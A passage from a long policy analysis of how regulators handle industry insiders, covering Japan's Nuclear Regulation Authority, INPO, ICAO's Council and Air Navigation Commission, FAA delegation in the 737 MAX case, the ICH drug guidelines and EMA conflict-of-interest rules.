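Japan's politicians decided to keep the industry off the board of their new regulator. A law passed in June 2012 created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), with a chairman and four commissioners. The prime minister appoints all five to five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of parliament, and may reappoint them. They must have excellent knowledge and experience of nuclear safety.

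Article 7 bars anyone who runs a nuclear business or works for one from serving as a commissioner. The ban also covers officers and employees of the operators' organisations, so a company cannot send someone from its trade association instead. The prime minister must dismiss a commissioner who acquires such a tie in office. Commissioners may not do other paid work without the prime minister's permission. The NRA must also publish rules on disclosing research donations its members have received from operators and on limiting further donations while they are in office.

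The Act bars only people with a current tie to the industry. In July 2012, the government added a cooling-off rule that candidates must not have worked for a nuclear operator in the previous three years or received more than a set sum from any one operator, according to Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided*. Because this rule is not part of the Act, a later government could drop it without changing the law, though parliament would still have to approve each appointment.

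Strict rules for the NRA's five commissioners do not control their staff. In January 2013 a senior NRA official gave an operator a draft report on geological faults under its Tsuruga plant, about a week before publication. The NRA removed him from his post (The Japan Times, *Senior NRA official axed over data leak*, 2013).

### When oversight by insiders seems to work

The oil spill commission wanted the oil industry to set up its own version of INPO but warned against copying INPO in every respect. The commission's reasons and the record at Fukushima suggest several conditions for using INPO as a model.

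Members need to be harmed by one another's failures. In the American nuclear industry, this happens through public opinion and through the utilities' joint insurer, which would quickly consider cancelling the cover of a utility that left INPO. Separation from lobbying also helps, and INPO does not campaign for nuclear power. The American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the oil industry's safety standards, was also its main lobbyist, and industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had sunk to a "lowest common denominator" that almost any company could meet.

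Members must also have few secrets to protect from each other. American utilities run a small number of well-known reactor designs, and a company loses little by showing a visitor from another utility how it maintains its pumps. Oil companies were more worried that inspectors from rival firms would see valuable technology. Nuclear power now faces the same difficulty, because dozens of new companies are developing their own reactor designs. INPO is negotiating non-disclosure agreements with some of them. According to Camacho, only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. Jack Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, also blames INPO. In *Why is INPO far more effective than*, he rates it far above the NRC but argues that the big utilities control it and are not inclined to welcome newcomers.

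Finally, the insiders need a strong public regulator behind them. The commission gave two examples of industries that policed themselves without one. From 2004 American investment banks assessed their own risks under a voluntary federal programme, which the government judged a failure and ended during the financial crisis of 2008. Electric utilities managed their coal ash under a voluntary plan until a dam in Tennessee gave way that same year and released more than a billion gallons of it. William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, wanted a body like INPO for oil only if it was "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

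The American nuclear industry may soon test this condition. In 2026 NRC staff proposed streamlining reactor inspections, partly in response to an order from President Trump to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. If the NRC inspects less because it trusts INPO, it will have less evidence of its own about whether that trust is justified, and a utility that ignores INPO's warnings may have less to fear than Philadelphia Electric did.

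## The International Civil Aviation Organization: a council of states and a commission of aviation experts

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal with 193 member states, writes the common rules that let aircraft fly safely between countries. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, gives aviation specialists a permanent body of their own, the Air Navigation Commission, whereas the IAEA's experts advise a Director General who chose them. The Commission prepares the technical standards, and a Council of states votes on them.

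ICAO's founders agreed more easily on technical rules than on economic ones. The United States wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. According to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, which favours an "ICAO for AI", the negotiators left most of this dispute to later deals between pairs of countries and settled technical matters such as weather reports and pilot licences.

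### How states get onto the Council

The Council is ICAO's governing board. The Assembly, where each member state has one vote, elects it by secret ballot every three years. Article 50 of the Convention requires the Assembly to give adequate representation to three groups: states "of chief importance in air transport", other states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and states whose presence ensures that every major region has a seat. The Convention has no formula for measuring importance. According to ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Four Additional Member States* (2026), each candidate chooses which group to stand in, and a state that loses in one group can try again in the next. To be elected, a state needs votes from a majority of the states voting.

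For more than 20 years the Council had 36 seats, normally divided into groups of 11, 12 and 13. In 2016 the Assembly adopted two amendments, one to enlarge the Council to 40 seats and the other to enlarge the Commission from 19 members to 21. Each needed 128 ratifications. According to ICAO, Ecuador supplied the last one for both on 12 June 2026, and they took effect immediately. The process took about ten years. The IAEA's members have been considering enlarging their own board since 1999.

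The Assembly filled the new seats on 20 November 2026. Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*. The Council had recommended treating all four seats as regional until the next full election, in 2028.

Russia still has a designated seat at the IAEA but has lost its seat at ICAO. The Soviet Union, and then Russia, had held a seat in the first group since the early 1970s. Russia failed to win a majority in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and again in 2025. Both times the Assembly moved the vacant seat to the regional group. States could vote against Russia by leaving its name unmarked on a secret ballot, without having to dispute its importance in air transport. Russia did not stand in November 2026. Ukraine's government attributed this to pressure from Kyiv, Washington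 and European capitals, and accused Russia of flying aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates and interfering with navigation systems, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *РФ відмовилася від балотування до Ради ІСАО завдяки спільній позиції України*.

### Who represents a state, and what the Council decides

The Council's members are states, and each chooses its own representative. Article 50 bars representatives from being actively associated with the operation of an international air service or having a financial interest in one. This excludes airline executives and shareholders, but the article does not mention aircraft manufacturers, airports or past jobs.

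The Council meets for most of the year, and each of its states must pay for a full-time delegation in Montreal, an arrangement that suits career officials. Toshiyuki Onuma, who became the Council's president in January 2026, has two law degrees and was a senior official in Japan's Civil Aviation Bureau before representing Japan on the Council, according to eTurboNews' *Toshiyuki Onuma of Japan elected President of the International Civil Aviation Organization*. The Convention gives the president no vote.

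As well as adopting standards, the Council rules on disputes between states about the Convention. In May 2025 it found Russia responsible for breaking international air law when a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. The Convention bars members from voting on disputes to which they are a party, a recusal rule that the IAEA's Statute lacks. Australia, which brought the case with the Netherlands, therefore could not vote, although it had a seat on the Council. The other members still judged the case as representatives of governments, most of which already had views on Russia.

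### The nineteen commissioners

Under Article 56, members of the Air Navigation Commission must have "suitable qualifications and experience in the science and practice of aeronautics". States nominate them, and the Council appoints them for three years and chooses their president. The Commission usually holds three sessions a year, each of about nine weeks with a break in the middle, so membership is close to a full-time job. The Commission has prepared the standards in 17 of the Convention's 19 technical annexes.

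ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* still listed 19 commissioners on 1 October 2026 because the Council had not yet filled the two new places. Most commissioners had a single nominating state. Eight European countries, including Austria and Ireland, shared one commissioner, and seven Nordic and Baltic countries shared another.

### From a panel to a cockpit

ICAO maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. One of them concerns the cockpit voice recorder, which helps investigators reconstruct an accident. Recorders used to keep only the last two hours of sound, so investigators sometimes lost the part they needed when the recorder kept running after an incident. ICAO's Flight Recorder Panel worked on a proposal to keep 25 hours.

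Each of ICAO's panels works on one technical subject. States, industry associations and ICAO's own staff can all suggest work for a panel, but the Commission must approve the project first. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes such groups as generally consisting of experts from states and industry. They may include an airline's safety manager, a manufacturer's engineer and an official from a national regulator. The panel works towards consensus, so an industry expert can influence the text at this stage without having a vote.

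The draft then goes to the Commission for a preliminary review. *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, by the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), mentions that representatives of other states and eight people from industry attend these meetings along with the commissioners. The associations of airlines, pilots and manufacturers also attend as observers, who can argue with the commissioners but not vote.

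If the Commission is satisfied, ICAO sends the draft to all member states and to interested international organisations, which normally have three months to comment. The staff analyse the replies, and the Commission settles the final text. A typical standard takes about two years. IFATCA's *Making SARPs* describes this process in more detail.

The Council votes next. ICAO's chart of the process shows that adoption takes a two-thirds majority, which was 24 votes in a Council of 36 and is 27 in a Council of 40. Industry also has observers at this stage. For example, CANSO, the association of air navigation providers, has observer status at both the Council and the Commission (CANSO, 2020). In March 2016 the Council adopted the 25-hour standard for large aircraft built from 2021.

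Even then, member states have three months to register disapproval, and a majority of them can stop a standard from taking effect. A single state cannot stop it but can decline to follow it. Article 38 requires such a state to notify ICAO of how its own rules differ from the standard. ICAO publishes these differences so that other countries know what to expect, but it cannot fine anyone.

Europe applied the 25-hour rule on time, while the United States kept its two-hour rule. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, and the voice recorder had recorded over the event before anyone secured it. Congress required 25-hour recorders that May. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, had opposed longer recordings to protect pilots' privacy. Its international federation had no vote at ICAO, but ALPA could oppose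 the same standard again in Washington.

### Influence without a vote

The associations consider the early stages the most valuable. The pilots' federation, IFALPA, sends specialists to the groups that draft standards. InterPilot (2016), its magazine, called this the federation's best opportunity to influence the standards. The Commission's preliminary review was the federation's last chance to get its positions into a draft before states received it. CANSO likewise tells its members that work on ICAO's panels lets them represent the industry's views in critical discussions.

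Industry groups do not always want the same thing. ICAO bars airline pilots from most international commercial flights once they turn 65. The airlines' association, IATA, has asked for a limit of 67, and ALPA opposes the change. The Experienced Pilots Association for Safety (EPAS), an American group lobbying in this dispute, complained in April that ALPA reaches ICAO through a federation with ties to unions in several Council states, while the United States had gone more than three years without a confirmed ambassador at ICAO (EPAS, 2026). But EPAS also reports that six of the ten states in the Council's first group supported continued study of the age limit and that nobody formally objected, so its account offers little evidence that the unions were in control.

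Observers have influence mainly through what they know. If a manufacturer reports that a new recorder will not fit an older cockpit, few commissioners can check the claim themselves, and a government without a large aviation authority would struggle to dispute it. Every state has the right to comment on drafts, but it needs an engineer to write a useful comment about recorder circuits.

### How independent the commissioners are

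ICAO maintains that commissioners do not represent any state or region and act independently in the interest of aviation as a whole. The Convention does little to protect this independence. Article 59 forbids the Council's president, the secretary general and the staff from taking outside instructions, but does not mention commissioners. Under Article 63, each state pays the expenses of the people it nominates. A commissioner who annoys their home government may not be nominated again, and may have to return to working for that government.

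Most of the states that nominate commissioners also vote on the Commission's proposals. Of the 19 commissioners in October 2026, 17 came from a state on the Council or from a group that included one. The other two were nominated by Côte d'Ivoire and Russia. The same person can even serve on both bodies. An ICAO list of delegates named one Argentine official as both his country's alternate representative on the Council and a member of the Commission. He could hardly have set aside his government's instructions when he acted as a commissioner.

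Some facts support ICAO's claim. The Russian commissioner, Sergey Nabokov, has a three-year term, so the Council must have appointed him after Russia lost its seat in 2022. Many governments that would not vote for Russia were evidently prepared to work with a Russian engineer. Commissioners nominated by seven or eight states are probably harder to instruct than those nominated by one, since those states would first have to agree on what to tell them. On most questions, such as the format of a weather message, a government is unlikely to have a position to impose.

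The Convention requires commissioners to be qualified experts, but it does not require them to be independent of industry. Article 50 bars Council representatives from having ties to airlines, but Article 56 has no equivalent rule for commissioners. A government could nominate an engineer on leave from its national airline without breaking the Convention.

### The dispute over the environment committee

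The sharpest criticism of industry's role concerns the Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection, which the Council set up in 1983 to work on noise and emissions. Its members are experts nominated by states, and its observers include the associations of airlines, airports and manufacturers. Environmental groups share one observer, the International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation.

The committee meets in private, and participants may not publish its working papers. In February 2025 InfluenceMap, a think tank that studies corporate lobbying on climate policy, reported that industry delegates had outnumbered climate experts at recent meetings by 14 to one. It concluded that the industry had captured ICAO.

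Defenders of the committee reply that industry attends only to advise. The members come from governments, and the Council makes the final decision. Defenders also argue that nobody can set a limit for engine emissions without the manufacturers' test data, which the companies would not share if competitors and journalists could read it.

The number of delegates is weak evidence of capture, because observers have no vote and 14 engineers may be covering 14 subjects. ICAO's first carbon dioxide standard for aircraft, which the Council adopted in 2017, is stronger evidence. When the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote the standard into American law in January 2021, it did not expect the standard to reduce emissions, because manufacturers' planes already met the limits or would have met them anyway.

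The committee can answer this as well. Its mandate limits it to recommending what is technically feasible and economically reasonable, and regulators have a good safety reason not to force untested technology into engines. A standard can also stop a company from making worse engines than it does now. But the mandate gives great weight to manufacturers' opinion of what is feasible, and outsiders can't see whether anyone challenged that opinion because the proceedings are secret. The committee could keep companies' data confidential and still publish its members' arguments and votes.

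### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

ICAO sets general standards for the design of airliners, but a national regulator decides whether a particular model is safe, and other countries largely rely on its certificate. For Boeing, this regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has long delegated part of the certification work to manufacturers' own staff. This gives insiders a more direct role than any observer has at ICAO.

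Under the programme that covered the 737 MAX, Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 employees who could approve tests and designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing chose and paid them. The FAA office that supervised the company had about 45 people. For each new aircraft, the FAA agreed with Boeing on a set of certification plans and decided which to keep for its own engineers. It delegated more of them to Boeing as the project went on, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for the MAX.

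The FAA had practical reasons for this. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than anyone at the agency.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. At first, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. A false reading from a single sensor could trigger it repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died.

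In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. A US House committee's investigation in 2020 found that at least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

In April 2019 the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former head of the American accident investigation board, chaired the review. Its members came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Boeing had no seat. The review was not fully independent, because the FAA had chosen the format and was partly reviewing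 itself. But the foreign regulators had a strong reason to ask hard questions, because they had accepted the American certificate once and had to decide whether to accept it again.

Their report that October made 12 recommendations. It found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. The details were scattered across documents that the company had not fully updated as the design changed. The FAA knew too little about the software, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. The reviewers also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and wanted these employees to be able to speak directly to the agency's engineers without fear of punishment. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39 percent of respondents had perceived such pressure.

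Another panel, the Transportation Department's special committee, viewed delegation more favorably. In January 2020 it concluded that the system was effective and advised the FAA to keep improving it. One of its two chairs had led ALPA, and one member had been head of safety at Delta Air Lines. Their backgrounds may have made them more trusting, though the committee had the broader task of judging the whole certification process, which had a very good record before the MAX.

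The MAX is evidence against letting employees judge their own employer's product on a regulator's behalf. Boeing set the deadlines and also paid the people who were supposed to object. INPO avoids this conflict by not sending reviewers to their own company's plants. The MAX is much weaker evidence against insiders' expertise, since people at Boeing knew things that the FAA needed to know.

Congress kept delegation but changed some of its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and the law forbids their managers to interfere with that work. In 2019, the FAA had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. It began to return part of that job in September 2025, with FAA inspectors and Boeing staff issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

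## Drug companies as members: the International Council for Harmonisation

At ICAO, industry associations can argue their case but cannot vote. Drug companies have a stronger position at the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), an association in Geneva that writes technical rules for developing and testing medicines. Their trade associations helped found it and are full members, and company employees draft its rules alongside government officials. However, only regulators can vote on whether to adopt a rule.

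National regulators and the European Union, not ICH, approve drugs. ICH's guidelines set out what evidence a company must give them. For example, the guidelines specify how long a company must store a tablet to show that it keeps, and how many people must take a drug before it goes on sale.

### Six founders

In the 1980s a company that wanted to sell a drug in Europe, Japan and the United States often had to repeat tests, because each regulator had its own requirements. Six organisations set up ICH in April 1990 to align these requirements. Three were public authorities: the European Commission, Japan's health ministry and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The other three were the associations of research-based drug companies in the same three regions. The World Health Organization (WHO) and Canada were among the observers.

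A Steering Committee of ICH's founders decided whether to take on each project (VNRAS, *Introduction to ICH Website*, 2017). The committee decided by consensus, so the companies could block a rule as easily as the regulators could. ICH also depended on industry funding, and IFPMA, the industry's international federation, supplied its secretariat.

Patients had no seat. Fernand Sauer, who represented the European Commission, recalls in ICH's anniversary history (2021) that the founding regulators thought the WHO was best placed to speak for patients. International patient organisations can now apply to become observers, but observers cannot vote. Some contributors to the history want patients more closely involved, while others think most guidelines are too technical for that.

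### Regulators get the final say

In July 2012 the founders agreed that regulators should make the final decisions on guidelines. Only regulators would chair the expert groups, and the three founding regulators could start work on a topic without industry's support if they all agreed (Gaffney, 2012, *ICH to Minimize Role of Industry in Harmonization Process*). Around the same time, the equivalent body for medical devices went further and re-formed with only regulators as members.

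A larger reform followed in October 2015, when ICH became an association under Swiss law. Lenita Lindström-Gommers, a European Commission official who chaired the new Assembly, listed the reform's aims in *ICH Reform* (2016). They included separating the regulators' role in decisions more clearly from that of the companies they regulate, admitting more countries, and relying less on industry money. All members would pay fees. According to IFPMA (2015), the Assembly declared at its first meeting that ICH's fundamental goals had not changed.

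The Assembly is ICH's governing board. It includes every member, admits new ones and adopts the guidelines. It normally decides by consensus, and if that fails, each member has one vote. Industry members can vote on some matters, but not on choosing guideline topics or adopting guidelines. Before regulators vote on a topic, they must consider industry's opinion in good faith.

A smaller Management Committee handles money and administration, screens proposals for new guidelines, and confirms who sits on each working group. Under the rules Lindström-Gommers described, the six founders, Canada and Switzerland have permanent seats, and the Assembly can elect up to four more regulators and two more industry associations. A full committee therefore has nine regulators and five industry associations. The companies cannot outvote the regulators there, but they help decide which questions reach the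 Assembly and who works on them.

### Who can join

ICH had 25 members after Nigeria and South Africa joined in November 2025, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2025). Hong Kong became the 20th regulatory member a year later, according to *HK joins int'l drug standards body* (2026). The other six members are industry associations, which now also represent makers of generic drugs, biotechnology products and non-prescription medicines.

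A regulator that wants to join must have attended at least three meetings in the previous two years and supplied experts to working groups. It must also have implemented three ICH guidelines, which cover how long medicines keep, the manufacture of active ingredients, and the conduct of clinical trials. An industry association must be global and must have taken part in ICH's work, and ICH's guidelines must affect it or its companies. Industry members must therefore have a stake in the regulated business, which would disqualify a commissioner at Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority.

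Each member chooses its own representatives, up to two in the Assembly. The industry associations send people who work for drug companies. In 2021 the European association's representative was a vice president of Eli Lilly, and the biotechnology association's worked for Roche. Neither was expected to be independent of the industry. The regulators' representatives are mostly career officials.

### Five steps to a guideline

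ICH's guideline on continuous manufacturing, Q13, shows how the work is divided. Drug factories traditionally make medicines in batches. In continuous manufacturing, ingredients go in at one end of a production line and finished tablets come out at the other without a pause. This creates problems for regulators. For instance, when a tablet is found to be contaminated, a company normally recalls the batch it came from, so someone has to decide what counts as a batch when production is continuous.

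The FDA proposed the topic, and ICH set up a working group in September 2018, according to a Taiwan government report on the project. The group included inspectors and reviewers from regulators as well as experts sent by trade associations. The members expected to finish in three years but took four, partly because the pandemic forced them to meet online.

In step 1, the working group drafts a technical document and revises it until its members agree. The rapporteur, who leads the drafting, can come from a company or a regulator, according to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*. Industry experts have the most influence at this stage because they know how the production lines work and can write the first draft.

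In the first part of Step 2, all of ICH's members, including the industry associations, try to agree on the technical document. In the second part, the regulators alone adopt it as a draft guideline and release it for public comment.

In step 3, each regulator collects comments in its own country or region, and the working group discusses them. Industry experts still take part, but if the rapporteur came from industry, a regulator takes over that role. This stage can take a long time and change the text. ICH released a draft of its new guideline on how long medicines keep in April 2025 and published the final version, with several modifications, on 26 November 2026 (RAPS, *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, 2026).

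In step 4, the regulators adopt the final guideline, and no company signs it. They adopted Q13 on 16 November 2022. In step 5, each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own law. ICH expects its members to do this but has no power to punish one that does not.

The regulators' final vote matters less than it appears to, because by step 4 the text has gone through two rounds of consensus that included industry, and the regulators have worked on it for years. They can still reject or rewrite it, but that would waste much of this work. The companies also supply many of the experts. In September 2024, the European industry association alone had more than 60 people on working groups, including two rapporteurs (EFPIA, 2024).

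### How many patients are enough?

In 1994, when the three industry associations still had an equal say, ICH adopted a guideline called E1 on how many people should normally take a drug before a regulator decides whether to approve it. E1 covers drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, such as high blood pressure.

E1 calls for about 1,500 people in total, including those who take the drug only briefly. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and at least 100 for a year. A little arithmetic shows what groups of these sizes can detect. If a side effect strikes 3 percent of patients within a year, each patient has a 97 percent chance of escaping it. The chance that all 100 escape is 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 5 percent. A group of 100 therefore has about a 95 percent chance of showing the side effect at least once. The same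 calculation gives these results for the other groups:

| People taking the drug | For how long | Side effect that would show up at least once, with 95 percent probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1,500 | Any length of time | 1 in 500 people |
| 600 | Six months | 1 in 200 people |
| 300 | Six months | 1 in 100 people |
| 100 | One year | 1 in 33 people |

The last row is the weak point. Suppose a drug damages the liver of one patient in 200, but only after eight months of use. The six-month patients would have stopped taking it by then, so the damage could appear only in the 100 one-year patients. There is about a 61 percent chance that none of them would be harmed, so the trials would probably miss the problem. If a million people then took the drug for a year, about 5,000 would suffer liver damage. With 600 one-year patients in the trials, the chance of missing the problem would fall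 to 5 percent.

E1's drafters chose the smaller number because most side effects appear in the first few months, and a larger one-year group would cost more and might delay a useful drug. The guideline also asks for more patients or longer trials when there is a specific reason to expect late harm, such as a finding in animals. But the drafters acknowledged that choosing 100 was largely a matter of judgement. Companies pay for extra patients and future patients bear the risk if there are too few, but only the companies had their own representatives in the discussion.

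### Lower standards?

John Abraham, a British sociologist, has made the best-known case against ICH. In *Trading risks for markets*, he and Tim Reed argued that ICH had accepted more risk to patients in return for easier access to markets.

Much of their criticism concerned animal tests. The FDA used to expect companies to test new drugs meant for long-term use on animals for 12 months. A 1998 guideline reduced this to six months for rats and nine for larger animals such as dogs. Companies had also normally tested drugs for cancer risk in two studies of about two years each, one in rats and one in mice. Since 1997, they have been able to replace one of these studies with a shorter test, for example in genetically altered mice that develop tumours sooner. Abraham and Reed doubted that scientific evidence had shown the new tests to be as protective as the old ones.

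ICH lowered the American requirement for the length of animal studies. Its nine-month standard for dogs was stricter on paper than the six months European regulators had accepted, but Europe went on accepting six.

Abraham explained such changes in *Pharmaceuticals, the state and the global harmonisation process* (2004) by arguing that regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States had come to see their main role as keeping their industries competitive in world markets. He called this a "competition state". If he is right, the 2015 reform solved little by taking the vote away from companies, because the regulators who kept it want much the same thing. That would be a form of regulatory capture that rules about seats could not prevent. His article is older than both reforms, so it cannot show whether the regulators have behaved differently since.

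### Countries outside the founding group

For most of ICH's history, countries outside the three founding regions used guidelines they had little part in writing. Canada attended from the start but joined the Steering Committee only in 2014. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, complained that the evidence suggested Canada was "harmonizing down". It added that supporters of common rules had generally ignored how these might limit Canada's freedom to regulate independently.

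The MSF Access Campaign, part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, complained more broadly that drug companies had outgrown the power of individual states to regulate them, but no international law held them accountable everywhere they operated. It said industrialised countries had promoted harmonisation instead.

Poorer countries also had reason to fear rules that were too strict. A limit on impurities that suits a modern factory in Switzerland might force a maker of cheap generic drugs in Africa to close, even if its products are safe enough. This is consistent with Abraham's argument, because large research companies can gain both from fewer tests on new drugs and from quality rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet.

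ICH has partly answered these complaints by admitting more countries. Egypt became the first African member, according to Citeline's *Egyptian Agency Becomes First ICH Member From Africa, Get Rights To USP*, and China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia also belong. But newcomers have to accept a large body of existing rules, three of which they must apply before joining. They also supply fewer of the experts. In May 2021, the founding members, together with Canada and Switzerland, supplied 58 percent of the 759 people on working groups.

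### The case for ICH

ICH's defenders point first to the waste it has prevented. A company can now use one set of data to apply for approval in many countries. This saves money, and fewer animals die and fewer patients take an experimental drug to answer a question that a foreign trial has already settled. Contributors to ICH's history credit common rules with bringing medicines to patients sooner. Several of these contributors worked for the industry, but some were regulators.

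Common rules can also raise standards. ICH's guideline on clinical trials, first issued in 1996, sets out the duties of researchers and the companies that pay them. Many countries have adopted it, including some whose own rules were weaker. Regulators also learn from one another in the working groups, where a small agency can get advice from FDA specialists it could not afford to hire.

How much patients gain from faster access depends on how much better the new drugs are than existing ones. Moscou (2018) reports that only one in nine new drugs offers a significant therapeutic advance. For the other eight, getting to market a year earlier helps the company more than the patient, and a safety test that takes an extra year would do patients little harm.

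The defenders' other main argument is that regulators keep the final word. The formal rules do give it to them, and they can also ask a company for more evidence about a particular drug. But regulators are under pressure not to depart from shared guidelines. The FDA warns its own staff that long delays in publishing ICH documents can undermine goodwill and trust among the members. ICH has also commissioned surveys of how faithfully regulators apply its guidelines, and the 2024 survey asked both companies and regulators for their views, according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. Companies are well placed to notice when a regulator departs from a guideline, but they are more likely to object to an extra test than to a missing one.

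### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Comparing old and new requirements cannot show who is right. Cutting a dog study from 12 months to nine lowers the requirement, but patients lose nothing if the last three months never revealed anything important. Researchers could check the old 12-month studies, count the drugs whose harmful effects first appeared after the ninth month, and then assess whether those effects mattered for people. Companies and regulators hold much of the data, so outsiders would need their cooperation.

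ICH has run roughly this kind of test on its cancer studies. From 2013 it asked companies to predict the results of a two-year rat study before it was complete, using everything else they knew about the drug. Regulators made their own assessments and later compared them with the results. After several dozen drugs, ICH concluded that the rat study would sometimes add nothing useful, and in 2022 it changed the guideline so that companies could argue for skipping it. This is better evidence than an expert group's opinion because nobody could adjust the predictions to fit the results, though rats are an imperfect guide to cancer in humans.

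Records of harm after approval would be more direct evidence. If E1 requires too few patients to be treated for a year, serious side effects that take many months to appear should often be discovered only after long-term drugs are on sale. A simple comparison with the years before 1994 would mislead, because doctors now report side effects more thoroughly and some regulators review drugs faster. Researchers could use drugs for short-term illnesses as a control, since these changes affect them too but E1 does not apply to them.

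Establishing who really controls ICH would take different evidence. Someone would have to compare what the companies wanted at the start of each project with the text the regulators adopted, and count how often the regulators insisted on a costly test over industry's objections. Voting records would be little help because members nearly always decide by consensus, and as of 2021 they had never needed a vote to choose a topic. One contributor to ICH's own history proposed a fund for academic research on how the guidelines affect drug development, so that ICH could rely less on expert opinion.

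## The European Medicines Agency: national experts under conflict-of-interest rules

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union. Drug company employees help write ICH's guidelines, but they cannot serve on the EMA committees that judge their employers' products. National governments choose most of the agency's experts, and a conflict-of-interest policy restricts what each expert may work on.

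### Who chooses the members

The agency's governing board, the Management Board, has 35 members, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Management Board* page. Each of the 27 member states has one representative, and the European Commission and the European Parliament have two each. Patients' organisations have two seats, doctors' organisations one and veterinarians' organisations one. The Council of the EU, where national governments meet, fills these last four seats from a Commission list that must include appreciably more names than seats.

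The Management Board controls the agency's budget and work programme and appoints its director, but the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use votes on medicines. After consulting the board, each member state appoints one member and a substitute to the committee for renewable three-year terms. Iceland and Norway also send members. The committee can choose up to five more people to supply expertise it lacks, such as statistics.

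Most of the committee's members work for their national medicines regulators. EU law forbids governments from giving them instructions that conflict with their tasks, so they have more freedom than a governor at the IAEA. But they still depend on their governments for their jobs and reappointment.

A separate safety committee watches for side effects once a medicine is on sale. Each member state also appoints one member to this committee, and the Commission adds six independent experts chosen through a public call. The Commission also appoints one member to represent health professionals and one to represent patients. The human medicines committee has no seat for patients, though it can consult them.

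When a company applies to sell a new medicine, two members of the human medicines committee, known as rapporteurs, lead the assessment with help from their national agencies. The committee tries to reach a consensus. If it fails, the majority's view becomes its opinion, and the dissenters attach their reasons. The European Commission makes the final decision, but it rarely departs from the committee's opinion and must explain in detail when it does. In practice, an expert panel decides whether Europeans can buy a drug, so any conflicts of interest among its members matter more than those on the Management Board.

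### From declaration to exclusion

EU law bars the agency's experts from having interests in the drug industry that could affect their impartiality. The European Medicines Agency (2024) explains what this means in its current rules, which it adopted in December 2024 and has applied since May 2025.

Before working for the agency, each expert submits a CV and a declaration of interests, and committee members must renew the declaration every year. The agency publishes both documents on its website. Its system automatically assigns each expert one of three levels: direct interests, indirect interests or none. Direct interests include working for a drug company, consulting for one, owning shares in one, and owning a patent on a medicine. Indirect interests include running a company's clinical trial at a hospital, receiving a company grant through one's employer, and having a spouse, parent or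 child with a direct interest. Experts do not have to declare shares held through a diversified fund that someone else manages.

The level alone does not determine what an expert can do. The agency's staff also consider the exact tie, when it ended and the role the person would have. For an ordinary member of the human medicines committee, the main rules are as follows:

| Tie to a drug company | While it lasts | For three years afterwards |
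| --- | --- | --- |
| Job, or consulting on general matters | Cannot serve | No part in decisions on that company's medicines |
| Consulting on one medicine | Cannot serve | No part in decisions on that medicine |
| Shares | Cannot serve | No restriction |
| Running a company's clinical trial | No part in decisions on that medicine or others for the same condition | No part in decisions on that medicine |
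| Close relative's job, consulting or shares | No part in decisions on that company's medicines | No restriction |
| Company grant to the member's employer | Can take part, but cannot be rapporteur for that company's medicines | No restriction |

Suppose a cardiologist leaves a drug company in January 2027. She could join the committee at once, but until January 2030 she could not discuss or vote on any of that company's medicines. She also could not chair the committee, because chairs must have had no industry job, consulting work or trial role in the previous three years. If her only tie had been shares, she could sell them and vote on the company's medicines the next day. This is lenient, but she would no longer gain or lose anything from the vote.

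A member who intends to take a job in the industry must tell the agency immediately, even before signing a contract. The staff then exclude that member from all further work. The policy does not impose a waiting period before the new job starts.

When only a few people have the necessary knowledge, the agency may invite someone these rules exclude to appear as an expert witness. The witness can give written or oral evidence, but attends only the part of the meeting where the company is also present and can question them. The witness must leave before the committee deliberates.

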